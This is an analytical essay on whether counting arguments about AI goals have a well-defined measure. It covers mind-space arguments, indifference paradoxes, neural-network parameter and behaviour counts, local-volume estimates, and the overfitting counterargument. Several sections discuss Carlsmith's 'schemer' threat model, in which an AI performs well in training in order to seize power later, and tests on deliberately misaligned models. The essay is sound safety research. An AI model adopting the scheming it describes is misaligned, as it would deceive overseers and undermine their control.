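# Whether fixing an architecture and a training run gives a well-defined measure over possible AI goals

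## Why "most possible minds" needs a measure, and the proposed repair

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start from the claim that engineers could in principle build a great many different minds, with a great many different goals. Only a small share of those goals would leave room for human beings to flourish, the reasoning goes, so an AI whose goal nobody has carefully chosen will probably have one that is bad for people. This is a *counting argument*, an inference that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities have it. A *mind-space argument* is an inference about future AI from the size or variety of the space of all possible minds.

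The words "small share" and "more" describe sizes, but the space of all possible minds comes with no *measure*, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities. "Most" has a meaning only once somebody has chosen a measure. A common repair is to count only the goals that a given neural network can represent and a given training process can reach, instead of all possible minds. A network on a real computer has a finite number of adjustable values, each stored with finite precision, so there at least seems to be something to count.

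### The trillion-bit bound

The usual starting point is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, says that people keep asking him what AIs will be like. He calls this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class. Humans do, because they share a brain architecture, but two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. On his map of possible mind designs, all of humanity is a tiny dot. Around it lie transhuman minds, which might be much smarter but would still be recognizably people, then the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into, and then everything else.

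He also points out that, even among only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, any claim that "all minds do X" has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and any claim that "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true. He concludes that we should resist claiming either that all minds do something or that none do.

This is reasonable as an argument about existence. A single counterexample refutes "every mind values its own survival", and a large and varied space probably contains one. The argument doesn't require drawing a mind from the space at random, and Yudkowsky offers no probability distribution over it. He closes by urging readers to discuss what happens "as a causal result of a mind's particular constituent makeup", which is very different from counting possible minds.

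In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges reads the essay as the first step towards a stronger claim. Gyges concedes that the essay never asserts a random draw, but quotes a later passage in which Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence "with a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. (A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.) Generating a utility function at random does require a distribution to draw from, and the quoted passage names none. Gyges's criticism of that sentence is fair, but a few quotations can't establish the broader claim that the whole case for AI doom is a counting argument at its core.

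The trillion-bit bound does not supply the missing measure by itself. It makes the set of descriptions finite, so one could give each string of bits the same weight. But a string describes a mind only relative to some code, so the weight each mind gets depends on the code. Suppose the code ignores everything after the end of a description, and all strings are filled up to the same length. A mind with a 1,000-bit description then has 2^1000 times as many strings as a mind with a 2,000-bit description, and therefore 2^1000 times the weight. Under a code that swaps the two lengths, the ratio is reversed.

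### Measures, probabilities and infinite lists

Length, area and volume are measures, and so is the number of members in a set. A *probability distribution* is a measure whose total is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the standard rules: no set has a probability below 0, the set of all outcomes has probability 1, and the probability of two non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their probabilities. A fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6, so an even number has probability 3/6. A loaded die that gives six a probability of 1/2 and every other face 1/10 also satisfies the rules, but its probability of an even number is 7/10. The rules don't determine which die to use. The loaded die lands on six half the time, even though five of its six faces show less than six.

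Infinite sets bring a harder problem, because some have no uniform distribution. For example, the possible goals might be to make exactly one paperclip, exactly two, exactly three, and so on without end. A uniform distribution would give each goal the same weight *c*, and the weights would have to sum to 1. But they sum to 0 if *c* is 0 and to infinity if *c* is positive. So no uniform distribution exists on a countably infinite set, meaning an infinite set whose members can be put in a numbered list. The same argument, applied to segments of length one instead of goals, rules out a uniform distribution over an unbounded line.

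The share of bad goals in longer and longer stretches of the list depends on the order of the list, so measuring it doesn't solve the problem. If there are infinitely many good goals and infinitely many bad ones, listing two bad goals after each good one makes the share of bad goals settle at 2/3. Listing the same goals with two good ones after each bad one makes it settle at 1/3, and neither list leaves any goal out.

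The proof relies on *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this rule is controversial. Without it, every goal can have probability 0 while the whole list has probability 1. But then the individual probabilities no longer determine the probability of an infinite set of goals, and many different assignments count as uniform, so "most" still has no single meaning in the cases that matter.

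Unequal weights avoid this difficulty. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to exactly 1, but someone has to choose the order of the goals. The best-known principled way to choose comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for learning from data that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter computer programs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend the method at length in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. It does give a measure, but the measure depends on an arbitrary choice of language. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who is also sympathetic to the method, points out in *Simplicity and indifference* that a language can be designed to express any given theory in a single letter. He thinks there must be a privileged language but admits that he doesn't know how to define it.

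Philosophers of physics have debated the same gap in fine-tuning arguments. Some argue that the constants of nature lie in a narrow range that permits life, which would be very improbable by chance and so calls for an explanation such as a designer or a multiverse. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, object that if a constant could have taken any value, we can't assign a probability to its falling in a finite interval. A life-permitting range from 1.000 to 1.001 is then no more surprising than one from 0.001 to 10,000,000, and hardly anyone would think the wide range called for a designer. A defender can accept that odd result and give up countable additivity. *Fine-tuning in the context of Bayesian theory testing* argues instead that the lack of a finite total measure is a problem for testing any theory with free parameters, so it can't be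 a special objection to fine-tuning. That is a fair defence, but it leaves the problem unsolved. A physicist has to bound the range or weight it unevenly before small probabilities mean anything, and a person who says that most goals are bad has to do the same.

### Equal chances for what?

When nothing favours one possibility over another, it is natural to give them equal probability. John Maynard Keynes named this the *principle of indifference* in 1921. It is hard to do without. Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Someone who knows only this but is confident that the gardener did it is making a mistake, and it is difficult to explain the mistake without the principle.

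Yet the principle gives contradictory answers when the possibilities can be described in two ways. The standard case is Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side under 1 cm is 1/2, since those lengths make up half the range. But the same cubes have volumes between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, and a side under 1 cm means a volume under 1 cubic centimetre. If all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8. If all face areas between 0 and 4 square centimetres are equally likely, it is 1/4.

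Other positive powers of the side give other answers. If the *k*-th power is uniform, the answer is 1/2^*k*, which is about 0.001 for *k* = 10 and about 0.93 for *k* = 0.1. One can therefore get any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing the scale, without changing anything about the cubes or the question.

The paradox also arises with finite quantities, which the repair depends on. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton constructs it on a board of thirteen squares arranged in a diamond, with rows of one, three, five, three and one. Somebody has picked a square by an unknown method. Indifference over the five rows gives each row probability 1/5. The top and bottom rows each contain a single square, and both squares lie in the middle column, so that column must have probability at least 2/5. But indifference over the five columns gives it only 1/5. The board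 is symmetric, so there is no reason to prefer rows to columns.

A common reply is to apply the principle only to the most specific possibilities, here the thirteen squares. Norton doubts that this helps in general. When two coins are tossed, the most specific outcomes do have probability 1/4 each, but that is because of the tossing. Two coins in a collector's display may well show one head and one tail because the collector wants visitors to see both sides. Equal weights on the most specific outcomes are right when some physical process makes those outcomes equally likely. Norton still holds that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them, but he drops the assumption that we must express this equal treatment as a probability.

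Giving equal weight to the most specific hypotheses also makes it impossible to learn from experience, as Schwarz shows with an example about ravens. There are 1,000 ravens, and the first 100 we see are all black. If every way of colouring the other 900 black or white is equally probable, the probability that all ravens are black is 1 in 2^900, or roughly 10^−271. However many black ravens we see, each unseen raven still has a 50 percent chance of being black. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have raised an objection of this kind to counting arguments about AI. Schwarz would restrict the principle to hypotheses that are equally simple and equally specific, though he concedes that it's completely unclear what his version implies for the cube factory.

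The wider dispute over the principle of indifference is still open, so a counting argument that relies on the principle rests on an unsettled assumption. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, holds that ordinary probability theory can't state the principle rigorously and constructs a formal logic that can. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* concludes that the principle's validity is undecided, because nobody has proved whether a consistent set of constraints of the required kind exists.

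### What a training run fixes

The example of the collector's coins suggests taking the probabilities from the process that produces AIs. For current systems, that process is neural network training.

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers encoding an input, such as the words of a question, into numbers encoding an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values, adds up the products, puts the sums through a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The *architecture* specifies how many layers there are and what feeds into what. It leaves open only the stored values, which are called *parameters*. A *parameter setting* assigns a value to every parameter.

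Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. (Reinforcement learning instead uses a *reward*, a score that is high when the network does well.) In *gradient descent*, the computer works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each shift from a small random set of examples.

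The smallest case has one parameter *w*, a network that computes *w* times the input, and a single training example in which the input 2 should give 6. The loss is (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 0 the loss is 36 and its slope is −24, so a step size of 0.05 moves *w* to 1.2, and the loss falls to about 13. The next step moves *w* to 1.92 and lowers the loss to about 4.7. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3.

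Now suppose the network has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and computes (*u* + *v*) times the input. Infinitely many pairs sum to 3, and each fits the example perfectly. The loss has the same slope in *u* and *v*, so each training step changes both by the same amount and their difference stays constant. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), and a run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2.5, 0.5). The starting point therefore determines which pair the run reaches. In real training, a random-number generator supplies the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and a single number, the *seed*, determines its output.

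A setting, or the network it defines, is *training-compatible* if it fits the training data or earns full reward. The repaired counting argument covers only training-compatible networks.

### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the most careful version. It is about *schemers*, AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith's overall estimate is that if standard methods produce a goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme, there is about a 25 percent chance that it will be a schemer.

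Suppose trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins within one training episode. To earn high reward without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal: it has to want gold coins, reward, or something that tracks gold coins very closely. A schemer can want almost anything over the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because performing well now helps it get that thing later. This assumes scheming is a good strategy, which Carlsmith doesn't take for granted. In this sense there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.

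Carlsmith's version already improves on the mind-space argument, because he considers only what remains after training eliminates everything that earns low reward. He compares the naive version to reasoning that cars must be very hard to build because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. That reasoning ignores what the builders do.

What Carlsmith calls the *strict counting argument* concludes, from the greater number of schemers alone, that SGD probably produces one. He doesn't see how to justify that step. It would follow if training worked like a uniform draw from the individual models that earn high reward, but the classes of model differ in ways that might affect which one SGD selects. It would also follow if, not knowing which models SGD favours, we gave each the same chance of being the favourite. But we could just as well be ignorant about which *class* of models it favours,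 and give each class the same chance. Suppose Bob is going out for dinner in an area with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican restaurant and one Thai restaurant. If we give each restaurant the same chance, the probability that he eats Chinese food is 10/12. If we give each cuisine the same chance, it is 1/3. This is the cube factory problem with a finite number of options. It is close to what philosophers call the reference-class problem, in which one case belongs to many sets and its probability depends on which set we choose.

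A lopsided count of goals is also weak evidence about the outcome if training is powerful enough. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can cut the space of goals at least in half. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the ratio, and he understands, from an informal conversation, that training a model with over a trillion parameters might take more than a million steps. He says that he made up the ratio. The halving is also an assumption, and however many steps there are, it lowers the ratio only if gradient descent removes a larger share of the schemer-like goals than of the others.

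Carlsmith finds the *hazy counting argument* more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think training would avoid them, scheming deserves substantive weight. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal, but it is the more defensible of his two because it depends less on the count. Much as in Yudkowsky's essay, the variety of schemer-like goals is a reason to take scheming seriously, and Carlsmith sets the probability by judgment.

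In a footnote to the word "more", Carlsmith grants that the space of possible goals isn't very well-defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs "an actual measure rather than a 'count'". He uses counting as a loose approximation to such a measure. He adds that the set of possible parameter settings on a real computer is finite, so those could literally be counted. Both remarks are correct, but the count would be of parameter settings, while the argument is about goals. Getting from one to the other requires a rule for determining which goal, if any, each setting has, and even then a count of settings is not a probability.

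So the repair has to pass four tests:

- **Does the measure exist, with a finite total?** The endless list of paperclip goals has no uniform distribution, and a replacement must do better.
- **Is it independent of arbitrary choices of description?** Rewriting the same networks in other units or another number format shouldn't change the answer, as it does for the cubes.
- **Does it match what training produces?** A count of the faces says little about a loaded die.
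- **Is it a measure over goals?** A measure over parameter settings supports a conclusion about what AIs will want only if each setting, or at least each trained network, has a goal that somebody could identify.

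## What a fixed number of parameters makes finite

A real computer stores a fixed number of parameters with finite precision, so a network's parameter settings automatically pass the first test, the existence of a finite measure. For *behaviours*, the functions from inputs to outputs that the settings compute, and for the volume of parameter space, finiteness depends on assumptions beyond the fixed parameter count.

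### Counting the settings

Suppose a network has *P* parameters, each stored in *b* bits. A bit has two values, so the network has at most 2^(*bP*) settings. For example, three two-bit parameters have at most 2^6, or 64, settings. The number can be lower because some bit patterns don't represent usable numbers. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 of the 65,536 patterns represent infinity or "not a number". The total is still finite, so a uniform distribution exists. If there are *N* settings, it gives each a probability of 1/*N*.

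A network with 62.5 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up a trillion bits, the same as Yudkowsky's bound. It has up to 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible settings, a number with about 301 billion digits, and larger networks have more. Finiteness is therefore no reason to move from mind space to a single architecture, because the set of minds within the trillion-bit bound is already finite.

Discarding the settings that don't fit the training data barely changes the exponent in the number of settings. If only one setting in 10^1,000,000 fit the data, about 10^301,029,000,000 of the roughly 10^301,030,000,000 settings would remain.

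The architecture does add something that the trillion-bit set lacked, which is a fixed code for reading the bits. Once engineers have chosen an architecture and a number format, the first 16 bits are the first parameter, the next 16 are the second, and every string has one meaning. But they chose the code because it makes networks fast and accurate, and nobody designed it to assign sensible probabilities to minds. (Standard formats also space their numbers unevenly, so equal weights on bit patterns are not equal weights on equal lengths of the number line.)

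The weights are still missing, too. A uniform distribution is available, but somebody still has to give a reason for using it.

Some researchers have used it to get definite answers. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose parameters can only be +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 parameters, and so 2^75,958 settings, a number with 22,866 digits. Its task was to sort small images into ten categories. The researchers wanted to know how many settings reach each combination of accuracy on the training images and on new ones.

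Nobody can check that many settings one by one, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The computer moves through the settings by flipping a few parameters at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings belong to each combination of accuracies. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate, and accepts a move to one with a higher estimate only some of the time. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate. Once the walk spends about equal time on every combination, the computer continues with smaller increases until the estimates settle.

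Among the parameter settings that classified every training image correctly, the estimated number of settings fell steeply on both sides of one test accuracy. A setting drawn uniformly from this group would therefore very probably have a test accuracy close to that value. So for these networks, "most training-compatible settings" has a clear meaning, and the test accuracy of most such settings can be estimated. The networks were tiny and had at most 600 training images, and these estimates don't show whether real training resembles a uniform draw.

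### Labelling a finite list of inputs

Theorists usually treat parameters as real numbers, so even one parameter has infinitely many settings and the 2^(*bP*) count no longer applies. The number of behaviours is still finite if we count only yes-or-no answers to a finite list of inputs. A list of *m* inputs has 2^*m* possible sets of answers, or *labellings*, and no network can produce more than that. This limit is the same however many parameters the network has.

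Most simple rules can produce only a small fraction of the possible yes-or-no labellings of a large set of inputs. For example, a rule with two adjustable parameters, *a* and *b*, might answer yes to numbers between *a* and *b* and no to all others. Given three different numbers, it can't answer yes to the smallest and largest but no to the middle one, so it can produce only seven of the eight possible labellings. Given 100 different numbers, it can produce 5,051 labellings out of about 1.3 × 10^30.

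The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of a family of rules is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For the interval rule it is 2. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which several mathematicians proved independently around 1970, turns this number into a bound. If the VC dimension is *d*, then the number of labellings of *m* inputs is at most

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *d*),

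where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*. In words, there are no more labellings than there are ways to pick at most *d* of the inputs. The interval rule reaches the bound exactly: 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051. As *m* grows and *d* stays fixed, the bound grows like *m* to the power *d*, while the number of conceivable labellings doubles with every new input.

The best-known results for neural networks concern *piecewise-linear* networks, in which the nonlinear function between layers consists of straight pieces. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with *W* parameters and *L*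 layers lies between *c* · *WL* log(*W*/*L*) and *C* · *WL* log *W*, for some constants *c* and *C*. So the capacity grows slightly faster than the number of parameters times the number of layers.

It is finite because, for a fixed input, the output of such a network is one of several polynomials in the parameters, depending on which units are switched on. The answer can change from yes to no only where one of these polynomials crosses zero. A finite list of inputs gives finitely many polynomials, which divide parameter space into finitely many cells. A cell contains infinitely many parameter settings, but they all give the same answers to the whole list.

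Bartlett and colleagues also bound the number of labellings directly. For a ReLU network with *W* parameters and *L* layers, their formula implies a limit of (4*emL*)^(*LW*) labellings of *m* inputs, where *e* is about 2.718 and *m* is at least *LW*. With 1,000 parameters, three layers and a million inputs, the limit is about 10^22,540 labellings, out of 10^301,030 conceivable ones.

Whether the VC dimension is finite depends on the arithmetic inside the architecture as well as the number of parameters. For example, take a rule with a single parameter *t* that outputs yes for *x* when the sine of *tx* is positive. Its VC dimension is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that it can label in every possible way as *t* varies.

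The proof of the lower bound for ReLU networks uses a related trick, storing a table of answers in the binary digits of certain weights for later layers to read. This only works if the weights have enough digits. On a computer with *b*-bit parameters, the number of behaviours can't exceed the number of parameter settings, however long the list of inputs. With 16-bit storage, the network with 1,000 parameters has at most 2^16,000 (about 10^4,816) behaviours, a much tighter limit than 10^22,540.

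A network that outputs numbers instead of yes or no can behave in infinitely many ways on a single input. For example, one that multiplies its input by a real-valued weight *w* can turn any nonzero input into any number. Theorists handle this with the *pseudodimension*, which is based only on whether each output is above a threshold set for that input. For networks of a fixed architecture, it equals the VC dimension. But it only counts patterns of outputs above and below their thresholds, and there are still infinitely many functions.

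If there are finitely many labellings, one could give each the same probability. This distribution would be legitimate, but it would generally differ from one that gives equal probability to parameter settings, because some cells of parameter space are much larger than others.

### Why volume is infinite

Volume is the natural replacement for counting when the parameters are real numbers. The total volume of parameter space is infinite, so volume can't be a probability distribution, and the regions of interest often don't have finite volumes to compare either.

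In the earlier example, the network computes (*u* + *v*) times its input and has to turn 2 into 6. Its loss is below 0.04 whenever *u* + *v* lies between 2.9 and 3.1. These pairs form a straight strip, because raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The strip is about 0.14 wide and infinitely long, so its area is infinite.

Real networks have such directions too. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, report them in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They checked the network's behaviour on images that never use several of the pixels. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the output on those images, so the region of similar networks is unbounded in those directions.

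ReLU networks have a second source of infinite volume, even if every weight affects the output. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this to prove that every minimum of the loss in such a network, except those where a layer's weights are all zero, lies in a connected region of infinite volume on which the loss is nearly constant. They take a small box of settings around the minimum and rescale the two layers, which moves the box without changing what any network in it computes. If the layers have the same number of weights, the moved box has the same volume, and a large enough factor keeps it from overlapping the original. Repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume.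 If the layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling in the right direction makes a single box arbitrarily large.

A network with two parameters, *u* and *v*, illustrates this. It multiplies its input by *u*, applies the ReLU and multiplies the result by *v*. For positive *u*, it turns 2 into roughly 6 whenever *uv* lies between 2.9 and 3.1. These values of *u* and *v* form a curved strip, whose area between *u* = 1 and *u* = 10 is about 0.46. The area is the same between 10 and 100, and for every further factor of ten.

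So plain volume doesn't determine what share of the training-compatible settings behaves well. If the well-behaved and badly behaved settings both fill infinite volumes, the ratio of those volumes is undefined until someone chooses a cut-off, and different cut-offs can give different ratios, much as different orderings of the list did for the paperclip goals.

### A finite measure, and how to estimate it

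Scherlis and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, replace volume with probability under the initialization distribution, from which training draws the starting parameters. This distribution is often a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero for each parameter. Its total probability is 1, so every region has a finite measure, but that measure depends on the spread that the engineers choose. If *u* and *v* in the first example each follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the endless strip has a probability of about 0.6 percent. With a standard deviation of 2, the probability is about 1.6 percent.

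They use this measure to ask how likely a random draw of parameters is to give a network that behaves like a particular trained one, the *anchor*. To compare the two networks, they run both on the same inputs and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities. The divergence is zero if the probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. A network usually counts as behaving like the anchor if the divergence averages less than 0.01 nats, the natural unit of information. For a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between 50–50 and 57–43.

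The neighbourhood of the anchor is the largest *star domain* in which the divergence stays below the threshold. A star domain contains the whole straight line from the anchor to each of its points. This makes the region easy to measure, but it leaves out networks elsewhere that behave identically. In the example with *uv*, straight lines soon leave the curved strip, so the neighbourhood of any one setting covers only a small part of it. The "local volume", which is the Gaussian measure of the neighbourhood, is therefore the probability of landing in that region. The probability of getting the same behaviour anywhere in parameter space could be much higher.

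To estimate the volume, the computer picks a random direction from the anchor and searches for the distance *r* at which the divergence reaches the threshold. With *n* parameters, the ordinary volume of a star domain is a known constant times the average of *r*^*n* over all directions. The Gaussian version replaces *r*^*n* with an integral along the line, which stays finite even if *r* is infinite. In principle, averaging over enough directions gives the right answer.

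In practice the estimate is far too low. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and *r* is 1 in almost every direction but 2 in one direction out of a million. Then the average of *r*^1000 is about 10^295, almost all of it from the rare long directions. But 100 random directions will almost certainly all have *r* = 1, so the estimate will be 1. Scherlis and Belrose say that on real networks this simple method's estimate is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too small. The probability of overshooting by a factor of 10^*m* is at most 1 in 10^*m*, so a larger estimate is nearly always a better one.

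To find the long directions more often, they use information the optimizer already keeps. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, stores a running average of the squared slope for each parameter, and small values suggest directions in which the parameters can move far without changing the network much. The method samples those directions more often and then corrects for the oversampling. This raised the estimates on all three networks they tested, which had from 4,810 to about 31 million parameters. They still don't know how close the improved estimates are to the true values.

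The largest of the three was Pythia 31M, a small language model. The estimated probability of drawing a network from its neighbourhood is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This is about as likely as correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The number is less exact than it looks because it depends on the threshold and the inputs. The probability falls roughly as the threshold to the power *n*/2, so with 31 million parameters, a threshold ten times stricter would add about 15 million zeros after the decimal point. The inputs for Pythia were 20 passages of text. A network in the neighbourhood gives nearly the same outputs as Pythia on those passages but could behave differently on others.

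Comparing networks is more useful than any single figure. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and poisoned another by adding a term to its loss that pushed it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both reached low loss on the training data, but the poisoned one did worse on new images. Its neighbourhood was the larger of the two for much of training, then became the smaller at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also diverged from the normal network's. This suggests that the initialization distribution does not give equal probability to the neighbourhoods of all networks that fit the training data.

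It is still a comparison of one neighbourhood with another. A claim about most networks requires the total measure of all neighbourhoods of each kind. If the badly generalizing neighbourhoods were each a thousand times smaller than the well generalizing ones but a million times as numerous, their total measure would be a thousand times larger.

Later tests have made local volume look less informative. EleutherAI found that it did not predict learning well in small networks trained on modular addition, where architectures with similar local volumes learned differently. EleutherAI also tried to use it to identify language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers don't want. Local volume distinguished these models poorly from aligned ones, and the misaligned models changed slightly less when the researchers disturbed their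 weights. The group has no plans to pursue the idea further. These results don't count against the existence of the measure, but they are a reason for caution about inferring a model's goals from it.

Finiteness therefore answers only the first of the four questions. A finite measure exists for networks with finite precision, for yes-or-no answers to a finite list of inputs, and for real-valued parameters under a Gaussian, but these are different measures. If Pythia's 31 million parameters are 32-bit numbers, weighting all bit patterns equally gives its exact setting a probability of about 1 in 10^(3.0 × 10^8). The Gaussian estimate for the whole neighbourhood around that setting is about 60 million orders of magnitude smaller. The estimator's tendency to undershoot may explain part of the gap, but the two measures would differ even if the estimate were perfect. Finiteness gives no reason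 to prefer either measure, and it doesn't show which networks training will produce or what goals they will have.

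## Counting behaviours, parameter settings or programs

Many parameter settings can compute the same behaviour. The earlier network that computes (*u* + *v*) times its input behaves the same at (0, 3) and (1, 2). If every setting has the same probability, a behaviour that a thousand settings compute is a thousand times as probable as one that a single setting computes.

The *induced probability* of a behaviour is the total probability of all the settings that compute it. For a behaviour *f*,

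P(*f*) = the sum of *p*(θ) over every setting θ that computes *f*,

where *p*(θ) is the probability of the setting θ. Every setting computes exactly one behaviour, so no probability goes missing and none gets counted twice. If the settings' probabilities add up to 1, the induced probabilities do too.

### A network with 27 settings

A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference between equal weight on parameter settings and equal weight on behaviours. It has two inputs, *x*1 and *x*2, each 0 or 1, and three parameters, *w*1, *w*2 and *b*, each −1, 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if *w*1*x*1 + *w*2*x*2 + *b* is above 0, and 0 otherwise. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings. There are four possible input pairs, so there are 2^4 = 16 conceivable behaviours, known as the Boolean functions of two variables.

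When *b* is −1, the sum exceeds 0 only if both weights are 1 and both inputs are 1. One setting therefore computes AND, and the other eight always output 0. When *b* is 0, the four settings without a positive weight always output 0, and the remaining five each compute a different function. When *b* is 1, the four settings without a negative weight always output 1, and the remaining five each compute a different function.

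| Behaviour | Settings | Settings left after (0,0) gives 0 | Settings left after (1,1) gives 1 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| always 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*1, *x*2, OR, AND | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| *x*1 and not *x*2; *x*2 and not *x*1 | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| not *x*1; not *x*2; neither; *x*1 or not *x*2; *x*2 or not *x*1 | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| **Total settings** | 27 | 18 | 4 |
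| **Total behaviours** | 13 | 7 | 4 |

Three of the 16 functions are missing. No choice of real numbers would make this network compute "exactly one input is 1" or its opposite. The third, "not both", needs a value such as *b* = 1.5, which the number format can't represent.

Suppose there is one training example, in which the input (0,0) should give 0. Of the 18 settings that fit it, 12 (67 percent) always output 0, but this is only one of the seven behaviours that fit (14 percent). The claim that most training-compatible networks always output 0 is therefore true only if we count settings. The choice of what to count also changes the predictions for new inputs. The probability that the network outputs 1 on (1,0) is 3/18 (17 percent) if settings have equal weight, and 3/7 (43 percent) if behaviours do.

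A second example, in which (1,1) should give 1, makes the two counts agree. It leaves four behaviours, with one setting each. These cover every combination of answers to the two unseen inputs, so either count gives a 50 percent chance of a 1 for each of those inputs. The counts agree here only because the second example happened to eliminate the one behaviour with several settings that the first example had left.

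The gap gets wider in larger networks. With ten inputs instead of two, the same design has 177,147 settings and 168,957 behaviours. "Always 0" is only one of those behaviours, but 7,168 of the settings, about 4 percent, produce it.

The counts also depend on details of the network's design. "Always 0" and "always 1" are equally simple, but "always 0" has three times as many settings because the network outputs 0 when the sum is exactly 0. If it output 1 in that case, "always 1" would have 12 settings and "always 0" would have four.

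### The argument that networks must overfit

The most discussed criticism of counting arguments about AI concerns a count of behaviours. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) responded to Carlsmith's argument that there are more ways to be a schemer than a non-schemer. They constructed a parallel argument with a conclusion known to be false.

The parallel argument is that we should expect SGD to find a network that *overfits*, meaning one that does well on the training data and badly on new data. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen, so there are "more" networks that overfit. Belrose and Pope note that before deep learning, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. A popular 2006 textbook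 illustrated the problem by showing that infinitely many polynomials pass through every training point, and almost all of them are terrible everywhere else.

Their numerical example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A complete input-output table gives one of those sums for each problem, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 tables, or about 10^430,100,828. The training data fixed the answers to 992 problems, which leaves about 10^430,096,561 tables that fit the data.

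Almost all of those tables are very bad at addition. If each table is equally likely, the answer to any unseen problem is equally likely to be any of the 19,999 sums, so a typical table gets about 0.005 percent of the unseen problems right. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of tables that get more than half right, but the number was too small for their software. Calculated with logarithms, the share is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. The real network, however, learned to solve problems that weren't in its training data.

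So training doesn't resemble a uniform draw from the tables that fit. As with Schwarz's ravens, a method that gives equal weight to every complete table can't learn anything about unseen cases.

However, the count includes tables that the network can't represent. Belrose and Pope calculate that writing down one table takes about 179 megabytes. A network with 16-bit parameters would need about 89 million of them just to have as many settings as there are tables, so a smaller network can't compute most of the tables. Perhaps networks generalize because they can't represent the bad tables.

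Belrose and Pope answer this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who poisoned classifiers much as Scherlis and Belrose did. The poisoned networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 percent on test data, where guessing gives 50 percent. Ordinary training of the same network reached 98.5 percent on test data. The poisoned networks were also close to the ordinarily trained one in parameter space. The experiment shows that some of the architecture's parameter settings fit the training data and generalize badly, so the simple explanation that the network can't overfit is wrong. It doesn't show how many such settings there are.

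Their other evidence is that wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, when the initial spread of the parameters and the step size are scaled to suit the width. Counting functions suggests that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions, most of which do badly on new data.

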